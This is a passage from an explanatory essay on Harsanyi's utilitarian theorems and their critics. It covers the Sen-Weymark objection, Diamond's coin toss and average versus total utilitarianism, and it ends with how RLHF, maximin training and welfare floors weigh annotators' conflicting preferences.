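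Sen and Weymark have shown that vNM utility might not measure welfare, but not that it doesn't. Mongin and Pivato complain that the most vehement critics confuse these two claims. They note that extra axioms can tie vNM utility to the strength of people's preferences, and say that each set of axioms needs to be judged on its merits.

Hosoya (2023), in *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories*, gives a result of this kind for the aggregation theorem. He considers a second scale, which measures how much each change benefits a person. If social preferences follow the sum of people's utilities on each scale, and society can combine one person's situation with another's quite freely, then the two scales must agree for every person. The square-root example suggests why. Two people with 5 units each have the same total as two people with 10 and 0, but the sum of the square roots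 is about 4.5 in the first case and 3.2 in the second, so no single ranking of outcomes can follow both sums. Hosoya finds this agreement so surprising that he suspects one of Harsanyi's axioms is much stronger than it looks, and he doesn't treat the result as a clear victory for Harsanyi.

### Replies to the objection

In his first reply to Sen, in 1975, Harsanyi argued that a society must be at least as rational as its members, so social preferences should obey the independence axiom too, according to Ma and Safra's *Fairness and Utilitarianism without Independence* (2016). This doesn't answer Sen's objection. Sen accepted that, if everyone obeys the axioms, the vNM value of social welfare is a linear combination of the vNM values of individual welfares, but he saw no obligation to use those values whenever one talks about welfare.

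In a 1977 rejoinder, Harsanyi accused Sen of wanting to act like a utilitarian while refusing to use the name. He thought that choosing policies by adding up vNM utilities while denying that they measure personal welfare was only an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sympathises with Harsanyi but says he clearly failed to grasp Sen's point. And if Harsanyi simply defines welfare as vNM utility, we can't describe a cautious person as giving up some expected welfare for security, even though such a trade seems perfectly intelligible. He also can't claim to have vindicated Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, unless Bentham's "happiness" happens to be the same quantity.

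The philosopher John Broome states the missing premise, which he calls Bernoulli's hypothesis after the eighteenth-century mathematician Daniel Bernoulli: one gamble is at least as good for a person as another exactly when its expected welfare is at least as high. If this is true, ranking gambles by expected welfare gives the same order as ranking them by expected vNM utility, so welfare and utility must be linear functions of each other. This rules out the square-root case, in which a person regards a coin toss between welfare of 16 and welfare of 0 as exactly as good as 4 for certain, because (√16 + √0)/2 = √4. Under Bernoulli's hypothesis, the toss is as good for that person as 8 for certain.

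As a claim about welfare, the hypothesis is hard to believe. It implies that if your life is going well, tossing a coin that will either double your welfare or reduce it to zero is just as good for you as keeping the welfare you have. Broome himself grants that the hypothesis looks implausible at first. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk offer some indirect support. Harsanyi's premises, together with the principle that it doesn't matter who has which level of welfare, imply that the right attitude to risk is the same for everybody. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest that neutrality then stands out because it treats gains and losses symmetrically. But this seems a fairly weak reason, since the shared attitude could just as well be a cautious one, which many people would find more sensible when their whole lives are at stake.

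Broome can avoid this difficulty by using the hypothesis as a definition. He doubts that we have a clear intuitive idea of how much better one life is than another, as opposed to which is better. Bernoulli's hypothesis gives us one. If a coin toss between a banana and a coconut is exactly as good for someone as an apple, then by definition the apple is halfway between them in welfare. Used this way, the hypothesis can't be false, but it no longer has any implications for how much risk to take, so Broome can't use it to show that a cautious person is making a mistake.

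Greaves develops this idea into a defence of Harsanyi. She thinks that before the 1940s, words such as "well-being" had no single numerical scale. Their meaning settled which lives were better than others, but not how much better. Similarly, everyone can tell which of two cubic packages is bigger, but "twice as big" could mean twice the width, twice the area of each face or twice the volume. Choosing one of these meanings makes the phrase more precise without contradicting what people said before. In the same way, Harsanyi was free to choose the vNM scale for welfare and then show that utilitarianism, stated in those terms, is true if his premises are.

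On this view, there is no separate fact about whether the people in P have welfare of 16, 4 and 1 or of 4, 2 and 1. If we adopt the vNM scale, the second set of figures is correct, and the observer who picks Q is choosing the higher average welfare. The observer still chooses the same society, but we describe the choice differently. Greaves concludes that the Sen–Weymark objection is about the meaning of a word.

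Greaves does not think every scale is equally good, however. Rankings of lotteries track, to some extent, how much a change matters to a person, since they show what that person would risk to bring it about. She sees no reason to expect the same of two alternatives. One is to count the distinguishable levels of happiness between two states, and the other is to use whatever physical quantity turns out to underlie happiness, such as the rate at which certain neurons fire.

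Health economists sometimes measure a state of health differently, by asking how many years in it would be as good as one year in good health. Suppose a patient says that two years with chronic pain are as good as one without it, which puts a life with pain at 0.5. The same patient might accept a gamble between a cure and a state worth 0 only if the chance of a cure was at least 0.8, which gives a vNM utility of 0.8. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that the first method assumes that welfare adds up over time. But the vNM scale also depends on an assumption, about gambles, and someone who finds the assumption about time more natural has some reason to take 0.5, rather than 0.8, as the patient's welfare.

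Greaves calls her conclusion about the word "well-being" tentative, and her defence covers only the spacing of each person's scale. She accepts the separate criticism that Harsanyi's theorems leave open how one person's units compare with another's, so she defends a weighted sum of welfare, in which one person's welfare might count for more than another's. To get equal weights, Harsanyi still needs the comparisons between people that the banker and the shoemaker could not agree on.

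### Diamond's coin toss

The economist Peter Diamond raised a different objection in 1967. He aimed it at the aggregation theorem, but it also applies to the impartial observer. Suppose the government has one indivisible good, such as a place on a kidney machine, which both Ann and Bob want. Each has a utility of 1 with it and 0 without it. The government can give it to Ann or toss a coin. If it gives the good to Ann, the observer has a half chance of being Ann, so the expected utility is 1/2. If it tosses a coin, the observer has a half chance of getting the good whichever person they turn out to be, so the expected utility is again 1/2. Harsanyi's observer is therefore indifferent. Diamond thought the coin toss could be better because it gives Bob a fair chance.

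Replacing welfare with its square root makes no difference here, because the square roots of 1 and 0 are 1 and 0. Someone could accept everything Sen and Weymark say, adopt a prioritarian formula like the one above, and still have no reason to toss the coin.

Harsanyi doubted that randomising had any value for fairness. In 1975 he added that, even if it did, a coin toss would be unnecessary, because "the great lottery of (pre-)life" had already given each child an equal chance of being each individual. This seems unlikely to satisfy Bob, because the observer's lottery is imaginary and nobody drew lots before birth to decide who would be Ann. If the government gives her the good, Bob never has a chance of getting it.

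*Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem* (Grant, Kajii and colleagues, 2009) traces this dispute to an assumption Harsanyi never stated. His observer faces imaginary lotteries over who they will be, which Grant and colleagues call accidents of birth. The people in the society face real lotteries over what will happen, which they call life chances. Harsanyi's independence axiom applies to both kinds and to mixtures of them, so it treats them as interchangeable. Grant and colleagues apply the axiom only to the lotteries each chooser actually faces, so the observer obeys it for lotteries over identities and each person obeys it for lotteries over outcomes.

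The derivation then goes as follows. Since the observer obeys independence for identities, the value of a policy is the average of the values the observer puts on facing that policy as each person. By acceptance, the observer ranks policies in the role of Ann exactly as Ann does, and Ann ranks them by her expected utility. The value of facing a policy as Ann must therefore rise whenever her expected utility rises, but it need not rise in a straight line. Let Ui(k) be person i's expected utility under policy k. With equal chances, the moral value of the policy is:

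W(k) = (1/n)(f1(U1(k)) + f2(U2(k)) + ... + fn(Un(k)))

Each f is an increasing function and can differ from person to person. Grant and colleagues call this generalised utilitarianism. To determine the functions, they also assume that whenever one person prefers one policy to another, somebody else has the opposite preference.

Suppose every f is the square root. Giving the good to Ann is worth (√1 + √0)/2 = 0.5. Under the coin toss, Ann and Bob each have an expected utility of 0.5, so the toss is worth √0.5, or about 0.71, and the observer now prefers it. The formula takes the square root after averaging over each person's real chances, so it gives a higher value to an equal division of those chances. The prioritarian formula takes the square root of each final outcome, when one person has already won and the other has lost.

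To get back to Harsanyi's average, Grant and colleagues add the assumption that the observer is indifferent between life chances and accidents of birth. In one case, the observer is Ann for certain, and a coin toss decides whether Ann or Bob gets the good. In the other, the observer has an equal chance of being Ann or Bob, and Ann gets the good for certain. The observer has a half chance of ending up with the good in both cases. The first is worth f(0.5), and the second is worth half of f(1) plus half of f(0). If the observer is indifferent between them, f(0.5) must lie halfway between f(0) and f(1). The same must hold for every other probability, so f is a straight line, and the formula becomes an ordinary average of vNM utilities.

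Anyone who agrees with Diamond has to reject this indifference. Ma and Safra confirm this with a different set of axioms that doesn't include independence. They assume that the observer never objects to mixing two policies about which people disagree, and that the observer treats the two kinds of lottery alike. Together with impartiality and respect for individual preferences, these assumptions imply utilitarianism. An observer who strictly prefers fair procedures must therefore value real chances above imaginary ones.

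It isn't obvious that an observer should always do so. Grant and colleagues describe a society in which everyone strongly dislikes uncertainty. An observer who doesn't much mind the imaginary risk might prefer people there to know their fates from birth, which would make the observer less egalitarian about chances than Harsanyi.

Their formula also allows for differences in how people feel about risk. Suppose the good can be divided, and the observer thinks any share is worth the same to Ann as to Bob. Ann regards a half chance of the whole good as equal to half of it for certain, while Bob regards the same chance as equal to only a third. An observer who accepts their preferences would rather face the half chance as Ann. Harsanyi's formula doesn't allow this. Ann and Bob have the same utility with the whole good and the same utility with none of it, so they must have the same expected utility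 from the half chance. To keep the formula, the observer has to say that a third of the good is worth as much to Bob as half of it is to Ann. That may be true, but Bob may just dislike gambling.

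## Uses in population ethics and in combining values for AI systems

In a footnote to his 1977 essay in Sen and Williams, Harsanyi writes that the mean gives "incomparably superior results" when we judge population policies. He doesn't say what these results are. The impartial observer seems to give a reason for preferring the mean, but only because the observer is assumed to be certain to exist. That assumption was harmless when every option contained the same people.

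### The observer's chance of existing

Suppose a government can create either a population of 10 people who each have a utility of 10 or one of 20 people who each have a utility of 8. An observer who is certain to be somebody in the chosen population expects a utility of 10 from the first and 8 from the second, and so picks the smaller population.

Now suppose there are 100 possible people, and the observer has an equal chance of being any of them, including those who are never born. If never existing counts as 0, the expected utilities are:

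10 people at 10: (10/100) × 10 = 1

20 people at 8: (20/100) × 8 = 1.6

This observer picks the larger population. In general, if n of the N possible people exist and their average utility is A, the observer's expected utility is nA/N. Since N is the same whatever the government does, the observer ranks populations by nA, their total utility. The observer still has equal chances and maximises expected utility, but the argument now supports total utilitarianism. N can be any finite number. If there are infinitely many possible people, the observer can't have an equal chance of being each of them, because the chances would not add up to 1.

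The second calculation also needs a meaningful zero, and the zero of a vNM scale is arbitrary. If we subtract 7 from everyone's utility, the observer who is certain to exist compares 3 with 1 and makes the same choice as before. The observer who might not exist now compares 0.3 with 0.2, if never existing still counts as 0, and switches to the smaller population. So someone has to decide which lives are exactly as good as never existing. The principle of acceptance gives only limited help. Ann may have a view about whether her life is better than never having been born, and the observer can adopt it. But she has this view only in the outcomes where she exists, so the observer would be judging her non-existence by preferences she would not have had if she had never existed.

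Some philosophers think that a chance of never existing makes no sense. A lottery prize is something the ticket holder gets, and a person who never exists gets nothing, not even a utility of 0. On this view, the observer is choosing which life to lead, so it is already given that the observer will have one.

Others find this too strict. No one is really going to become Cleopatra either, and if we can imagine a chance of being her, it seems no harder to imagine a chance of not existing. People also appear to compare existence with non-existence quite often. Someone in constant agony may wish never to have been born, and we understand what they mean.

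The observer who is certain to exist faces a further difficulty. Suppose Ann belongs to both populations. This observer has a 1/10 chance of being Ann in the smaller one and a 1/20 chance in the larger one, so Ann's utility gets half as much weight in the larger population just because it has ten more people. The observer who might not exist has a 1/100 chance of being Ann in both. One of Harsanyi's two reasons for equal chances was that they express equal concern for everyone's interests, and if they do, it is odd for Ann's weight to depend on how many other people there are. But the observer who might not exist divides most of the chances among people who are never born, and it is hard to see how leaving them out could be unfair to anybody.

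The observer therefore can't settle whether the average or the total is better, because we first have to decide whom the observer might turn out to be. That decision is most of what the two sides disagree about.

### Two Hells and the ancient Egyptians

Average utilitarianism can also be tested on particular cases, such as the two hells that the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In Hell One, ten innocent people suffer great agony for fifty years. In Hell Two, ten million innocent people suffer the same agony for fifty years less one day. Each person in Hell Two suffers slightly less, so average utility is higher there, and average utilitarianism implies that Hell Two is better. If a day of agony has a utility of −1, the averages are about −18,262 and −18,261, while the totals are about −183,000 and −183 billion.

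An observer certain to be a victim in either hell would be right to choose Hell Two, since it means one day less of agony. It is much harder to believe that this makes Hell Two the better outcome. An observer who might not exist would choose Hell One, because the chance of being one of the victims is a million times higher in Hell Two.

Average utilitarianism has a similar problem when most lives are good. If ten people each have a utility of 10, adding one person with a utility of −1 reduces the average to 99/11 = 9, while adding ten people with a utility of 7 each reduces it to 170/20 = 8.5. A negative utility means a life worse than never existing, so average utilitarianism ranks creating one person with such a life above creating ten people whose lives are good.

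Total utilitarianism avoids these results but implies what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a huge population of people whose lives are barely worth living can be better than a small population of people with very good lives. For example, two thousand people with a utility of 0.1 each have a total of 200, twice the total of ten people with a utility of 10 each. Harsanyi may well have had such cases in mind when he said the mean gives better results, and many people share his reaction to them.

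Another objection to the average is that it makes the value of a new life depend on people who have nothing to do with it. If n people have an average utility of A, adding someone with a utility of u changes the average by:

(nA + u)/(n + 1) − A = (u − A)/(n + 1)

Under average utilitarianism, a new life improves the outcome only if its utility, u, is greater than A, the average for everyone else who ever lives. Suppose a couple could have a child whose utility would be 7, with no effect on anyone else. If A is 6, having the child would make things better. If archaeologists discover that the ancient Egyptians lived so well that A is really 8, having the child would make things worse. This seems absurd, because the couple should not need to study Egyptology before deciding. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite a 1981 discussion by Jeff McMahan for this objection.

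Averaging only over people who are alive now doesn't fully avoid this problem, because the couple would still need to know about living people whom they will never meet or affect. Under this version, the death of someone below the average also counts as an improvement. In society P, where the three members have 16, 4 and 1, the death of the worst-off person would raise the average from 7 to 10. An average over everyone who ever lives doesn't have this consequence, because the dead still count, but for the same reason it includes the Egyptians.

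### Unaffected people

For fixed populations, Harsanyi accepted a principle that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk state as follows: if two outcomes differ only in how they affect two people, which outcome is better doesn't depend on anybody else's situation. The principle belongs to a third argument for adding utilities, which Marcus Fleming first developed in 1952. Unlike the observer argument and the aggregation theorem, this argument doesn't use probabilities.

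They use an example with three people, Ann, Bob and Cat, who each have some fruit, to show how this leads to a sum. They take a small benefit to Ann as the unit and divide Bob's fruit into steps that each matter morally as much as that benefit, then do the same for Cat. A step for Bob may be larger when he already has plenty of fruit, but its value compared with Ann's benefit doesn't depend on what Cat has. They then use one of Bob's steps as the unit to divide the rest of Ann's fruit in the same way. Everyone's steps are now worth the same, so we can compare outcomes by counting steps.

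The average satisfies this principle when the same people exist in every outcome, but the couple's decision shows that it fails a natural extension of the principle to new lives. Harsanyi isn't strictly contradicting himself, because he can say that the principle covers only effects on people who exist either way, and that creating a child doesn't affect the child in this sense.

However, the reasons for the principle seem to apply equally to new lives. Fleming thought it lets us disregard our ignorance about parts of the world we can't affect, and gave Martians and people in the far future as examples. Harsanyi saw it as a way to make moral judgements depend only on the individuals concerned. But a couple who used the average to decide whether to have a child would need to know how well off the Martians are. To defend his footnote, Harsanyi would have to explain why the welfare of unaffected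 people is irrelevant to dividing benefits but relevant to creating lives. This difference doesn't follow from the observer argument, because assuming that the observer is certain to exist only gives the average again.

### Pooled preferences in AI training

Developers of AI systems usually start with a given group of people, so the dispute about population size matters less to them, but they still have to weigh those people against one another. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method of training language models, annotators pick which of two responses to the same prompt they prefer. The developers use all the annotators' choices to fit a single reward model, which scores responses, and then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. When annotators disagree, this procedure weighs their preferences in some way, whether or not anyone has thought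 about how they should be weighed.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) work out the balance under certain assumptions in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. They mainly assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features of the response, and that people use the model on the same mixture of questions as in training. Under these assumptions, fitting one model to the pooled choices has the same expected effect on everyone's welfare as picking an annotator at random for each question and following that person's choice. Someone who supplies twice as many of the labels is twice as likely to be picked.

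The random-annotator rule differs from Harsanyi's equal chances because it takes no account of how much each person stands to gain or lose. Suppose one person in ten gains 10 if the model gives response A rather than response B, and the other nine lose 1 each. An observer with an equal chance of being each person expects to gain (10 − 9)/10 = 0.1 from A, and so chooses it. The random-annotator rule gives each annotator an equal chance of deciding, so if everyone labels without mistakes, it yields B nine times out of ten.

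Wojtowicz and colleagues don't mention the impartial observer, but they cite Harsanyi's aggregation theorem to justify judging models by a weighted sum of utilities. The theorem doesn't fix the weights, so they leave these to the designer.

The designer also needs to put everyone's utilities on a common scale, and annotators' choices don't provide one. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that a person chooses response x over response y with probability:

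1/(1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y))))

Here u is the person's utility and β measures how reliably they choose the response with the higher utility. If we double all of someone's utilities and halve their β, every probability stays the same. A person who picks x 99 times out of 100 may care a great deal about the difference, or may just be a careful judge of small differences. Adding a constant to all their utilities also leaves the probabilities unchanged. So even unlimited data about each person's choices would not determine the unit or the zero of their scale. Harsanyi hoped psychological laws would solve this problem.

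### Average utility as a benchmark

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, avoid this problem by assuming that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone has the same β. They then ask how close a training method can get to the highest possible average utility. Their measure, distortion, is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average to the average the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that users may get only half the average utility that was possible.

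Even on these generous assumptions, people's choices may not reveal which response has the highest average utility. Suppose people choose a response worth 1 to them over one worth 0 in 99 per cent of comparisons, which makes β about 4.6. Suppose also that 19 people out of 100 value response A at 1 and every other response at 0, while the other 81 value A at 0 and every other response at 0.1. The minority nearly always choose A. The majority have only a slight preference against A, so they choose it by mistake about 39 per cent of the time. Overall, A wins about (0.19 × 0.99) + (0.81 × 0.39), or half, of its comparisons, and so does every other response. Yet the average utility of A is 0.19, while that of each other response is about 0.08.

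If each person makes only one comparison, no method can distinguish A from the others here, however many people take part. Gölz and colleagues use populations of this kind to prove that no method can then guarantee a distortion below about 2.3 at this value of β. One existing method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves this limit. Without scoring responses, it looks for a mixture of them that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any other permitted mixture.

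RLHF does worse. Gölz and colleagues prove a bound of about 5.5 for RLHF, the square of the other figure, when nothing limits how far training can move the language model. In practice, developers also keep the model close to its original version, and the worst-case distortion of RLHF then grows exponentially with β. This can happen because the reward model fits the pairs that annotators see most often, so the language model may choose the much worse of two responses that annotators seldom compared. These are worst cases, so they don't show how much average utility any actual model loses.

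For a randomly chosen user, average utility is also expected utility, so the benchmark has the same formula as Harsanyi's. But Gölz and colleagues don't cite him or give an argument for averaging. They call high average utility a "minimal requirement" and say it isn't sufficient for success with a varied group of users. A developer who already wants a high average can use their theorems to get one. The theorems also assume a fixed population of users. A company that measured average satisfaction among its current users could improve the figure by driving away the unhappy ones, much as a death can raise the average in society P.

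### Maximin and welfare floors

An earlier proposal replaced the average with the minimum. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, sort annotators into groups with similar preferences and fit a separate reward model to each group. At each training step, they find the group that the language model serves worst and adjust the model in that group's favour. They take the idea from Amartya Sen's discussion of the egalitarian rule and cite neither Harsanyi nor Rawls.

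Their experiments used small models and artificial annotators. In one, GPT-4 simulated the members of two groups with different tastes. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model correctly predicted 70 per cent of one group's choices. When the other group was ten times larger, this fell to 42 per cent, which is worse than guessing. Chakraborty and colleagues then compared trained language models with the original model, using GPT-4 as the judge. The maximin model won 57.5 per cent of comparisons by the larger group's standards and 60 per cent by the smaller group's. The model trained on a single reward, using the ten-to-one mixture, won 55 and 45 per cent. With only 50 test prompts, the gain for the larger group means little, but the gain for the smaller group is substantial.

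Maximin also requires a common scale. Suppose response A scores 3 for the first group and 0 for the second, while B scores 1 for both. Maximin picks B. Now add 5 to all of the second group's scores, which fits that group's choices equally well. The lowest score is now 3 for A and 1 for B, so maximin picks A. The average picks A both times, because adding a constant raises both averages equally. If we instead multiply the second group's original scores by 4, the average switches to B, with 2.5 against 1.5. Annotators' choices alone don't show which group is worse off, which maximin requires, or how one group's gains compare with another's losses, which the average requires.

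The result also depends on how the developer divides people into groups. A group of three people counts as much as a group of three million if it is the worst served.

Wojtowicz and colleagues later placed maximin at one end of a range of rules. Each rule maximises the weighted sum of utilities while keeping everyone's welfare at or above a chosen floor. The solution gives extra weight only to people who would otherwise fall below the floor. When the floor is low enough that nobody needs extra weight, the result is the ordinary weighted sum. Setting the floor as high as it can go makes the worst-off person as well off as possible, as maximin requires.

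They tried this on the choices of 2,387 people who had compared responses from language models. When they maximised the sum without a floor, some people did worse than if the model had chosen between responses at random. Pooled training also left some people worse off than random choice would have. A floor prevented these losses but lowered average welfare, and a higher floor lowered it more. Most of this drop came from protecting a few people whose preferences conflicted with everyone else's. A developer who thinks pure maximin lowers average welfare too much could therefore still protect people from the worst losses, but would have to decide how much protection is worth the loss to others.

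### A language model behind the veil

Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, uses the observer's equal chances directly. He suggests that a language model might come closer than a person to choosing without a social position, because it has learned from many people's writing and has no class, race or income of its own. He doesn't claim this makes it impartial. Rich and literate societies produce more text than others, and developers shape the model's moral language in later training, so the model doesn't give everyone equal weight.

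Neuman proposes to test how models choose between policies under several conditions. In one, the model has an assigned identity, such as employer or worker. In another, it knows only that it might occupy any position. In a third, it has an equal chance of becoming each person. He separates the last two because Harsanyi's argument depends on equal chances as well as on the veil of ignorance. To stop models from repeating familiar political opinions, he would use invented groups, such as the Orins and the Belans, described by their size, income, health and exposure to risk.

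A choice between societies P and Q could test whether a model follows Harsanyi's observer or maximin, since the two favour different societies. The test works only if the model is given people's utilities. If it is given only their incomes, it might choose the more equal society because it gives most weight to the worst-off, or because it maximises expected utility and assumes that an extra dollar is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one.
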